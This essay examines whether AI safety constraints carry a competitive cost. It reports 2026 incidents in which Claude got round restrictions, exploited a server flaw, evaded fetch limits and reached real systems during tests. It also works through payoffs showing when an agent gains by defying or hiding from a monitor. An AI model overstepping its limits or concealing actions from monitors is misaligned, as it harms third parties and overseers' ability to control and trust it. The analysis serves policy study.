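According to a related argument from 2023, constraints often make a model worth paying for. A raw model can write a much wider range of texts than a trained one, but most of them are useless, and customers gladly give up that range for reliability. There is also no demand for some abilities. Nobody today would pay for an AI system that plans billions of years ahead, so limiting how far ahead it plans might barely reduce its value to customers.

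The case for limiting how far ahead a system plans resembles the viability argument, since in both cases the constraint removes only options that the agent or its users had no good reason to choose. But it is hard to decide where to set the limit. Planning a year ahead is more valuable than planning a week ahead, so competing developers have a reason to keep extending it. Even a system that plans only three months ahead could do a lot of damage in that time, for example by stopping people from building a rival system.

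Whether the alignment tax is negative depends on the baseline. Suppose a raw model completes 30 of 100 tasks. The same model completes 82 if its developers train it only to be helpful, and 80 if they train it to be both helpful and harmless. The tax on the helpful and harmless model is then −50 tasks relative to the raw model, but 2 relative to the helpful-only model. A developer deciding whether to leave out harmlessness training is choosing between 82 and 80, so the second comparison is the relevant one.

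For a fixed goal and a perfect optimiser, no safety constraint can have a tax below zero. A negative figure means either that the developer hadn't found the best unconstrained system or that the goal changed between the two measurements. Human feedback can produce a negative figure in both ways, because it teaches the model to do tasks it previously did badly and replaces the goal of continuing text with the goal of pleasing users.

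The supporters' examples still matter because real developers haven't found the best system, and a discovery from safety research may be the cheapest way to improve the one they have. In that case, they have a commercial reason to use it. But if they could get the same improvement for less another way, the extra money they spend on safety is a tax.

A discovery can also make AI more useful without making safe AI more competitive. Suppose developers need ten months to build a safe system and six to build an unsafe one with the same abilities, and a method from safety research saves two months on both. The research was worthwhile, but the safe system still takes four months longer. To close that gap, the method would have to help safe systems more than unsafe ones, for instance because its benefits disappear when developers remove the safety part.

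### Does unsafe conduct cost an AI system its freedom to act?

Another argument is closer to viability theory. When an AI system behaves unsafely, people restrict it, and a restricted system can do less. Safe systems avoid these restrictions, so they should outcompete unsafe ones in the long run. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published several accounts of unsafe conduct by its own models, and these can be used to test the argument.

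*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world effects. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

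So unsafe conduct did lead to a loss of freedom, and not only for the models that caused it. The suspension covered all of Anthropic's internal evaluations, including those of models that had done nothing wrong. Its researchers also lost a way of testing models under realistic conditions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) describes a similar response to earlier incidents. Anthropic reassigned whole teams, and each had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

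If every model loses access when one of them misbehaves, a careful model gains no advantage over a careless one. The careless model may even do better, because only it benefited from the forbidden action. In most of the October cases, Claude couldn't finish its task within the restrictions and worked around them instead of stopping. A model that stopped would have left the task undone, so for that single task the safety rule was a binding constraint.

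**The loss also depends on detection.** In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of its hacking skills. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic found three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, and found it only in August while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator, so the incident had no consequences for the model for about seven months.

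Faster detection can shorten the delay between an act and the loss it causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The restriction is immediate and applies only to the model that acted.

Yet ending the task may not be enough to make the unsafe action unprofitable. Suppose a task is worth 10 to an agent, and the agent can complete it only by getting round a restriction. If it stops, it gets nothing. If it goes ahead and a monitor catches it with probability $q$, it gets 10 with probability $1-q$ and otherwise suffers a further loss $L$. Going ahead is the better choice whenever

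$$10\,(1-q)>q\,L.$$

If getting caught only ends the task, $L$ is zero, and the agent still gains on average by going ahead, even when the monitor catches nine attempts in ten. If the monitor catches half, the agent must lose more than 10 in addition to the task to have a reason to stop. If 20 models share the loss equally, the total must exceed 200 before the responsible model has a reason to stop.

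A heavier penalty can also make concealment worthwhile. Suppose $L$ is 10 and the monitor catches 90 per cent of open attempts but only 30 per cent of hidden ones. An open attempt is then worth −8 on average and a hidden one 4, before accounting for the effort of hiding it. If that effort reduces the value by less than 4, the agent does better by hiding than by stopping. This assumes the agent understands the monitor, and Anthropic's reports don't establish that Claude reasoned this way.

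An agent also has to take the later loss into account when it acts. Developers often train language models on separate tasks and score each one independently. If Anthropic withdraws internet access months later, neither those scores nor the model's parameters change. The incident affects future behaviour only if developers use it to train the next model or redesign the task. In viability terms, the model behaves like an agent with a very short horizon, and the rule protects later work that training gave the model no reason to value.

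Anthropic also meant the suspension to be temporary, and planned to restore internet access once it had confirmed its security and monitoring measures. The prospect of regaining access reduces the benefit of caution, just as a driver gains less from conserving fuel when a truck can bring more.

The argument is no stronger if the competitors are companies instead of models. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. It found no other incident of similar or greater severity. A company that never searched would have saved that expense and might have avoided the bad publicity and the suspension. If two companies have equally unsafe models, the one that looks for problems and reports them can lose more than the one that doesn't, at least until an outsider notices the other's problems.

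A regulator could change this by requiring every company to search, or customers could by refusing to buy from those that don't. Even so, safe systems might keep their freedom and still lose a short contest, as the careful agents did when risky rivals grew faster. Unsafe conduct reduces an AI system's freedom to act only where people detect the conduct and restrict the system before the system has gained more than it loses.

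### The price of waiting

Anthropic's most visible sacrifice for safety in late 2026 was a delay in training its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. His two main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and to protect its *weights*, the learned parameters needed to copy it. He said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

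This takes time, and Amodei considers the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead if rivals carried on as before. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, so by his account the company's alignment tax has been positive.

Amodei thinks safety can bring commercial benefits. Some people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies often become interested in adopting it too. If he is right, competition for staff can raise safety standards even while competition for customers lowers them. But the benefit comes from employees who prefer to work for a careful company, not from any options the practice preserves for the AI system.

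The effect of a delay depends on what one measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model in which the six-week pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, mainly because the company's other research continues during the pause. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. A LessWrong commenter on the essay asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of training and would have spent the next weeks refining those models anyway. If so, the pause would set the company back by less than six weeks.

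Lifland expects a longer delay from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. He estimates that keeping to it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei also suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The measures that slow progress most are also likely to put a company at the greatest disadvantage if its rivals don't adopt them.

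The six-week pause may still preserve the important option of training the model later with better security. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so a company that trains a powerful model before it can secure the weights risks a loss it cannot undo. Waiting is worthwhile only if the reduction in expected harm from better security outweighs the harm from the delay, and a lost lead may also be hard to recover.
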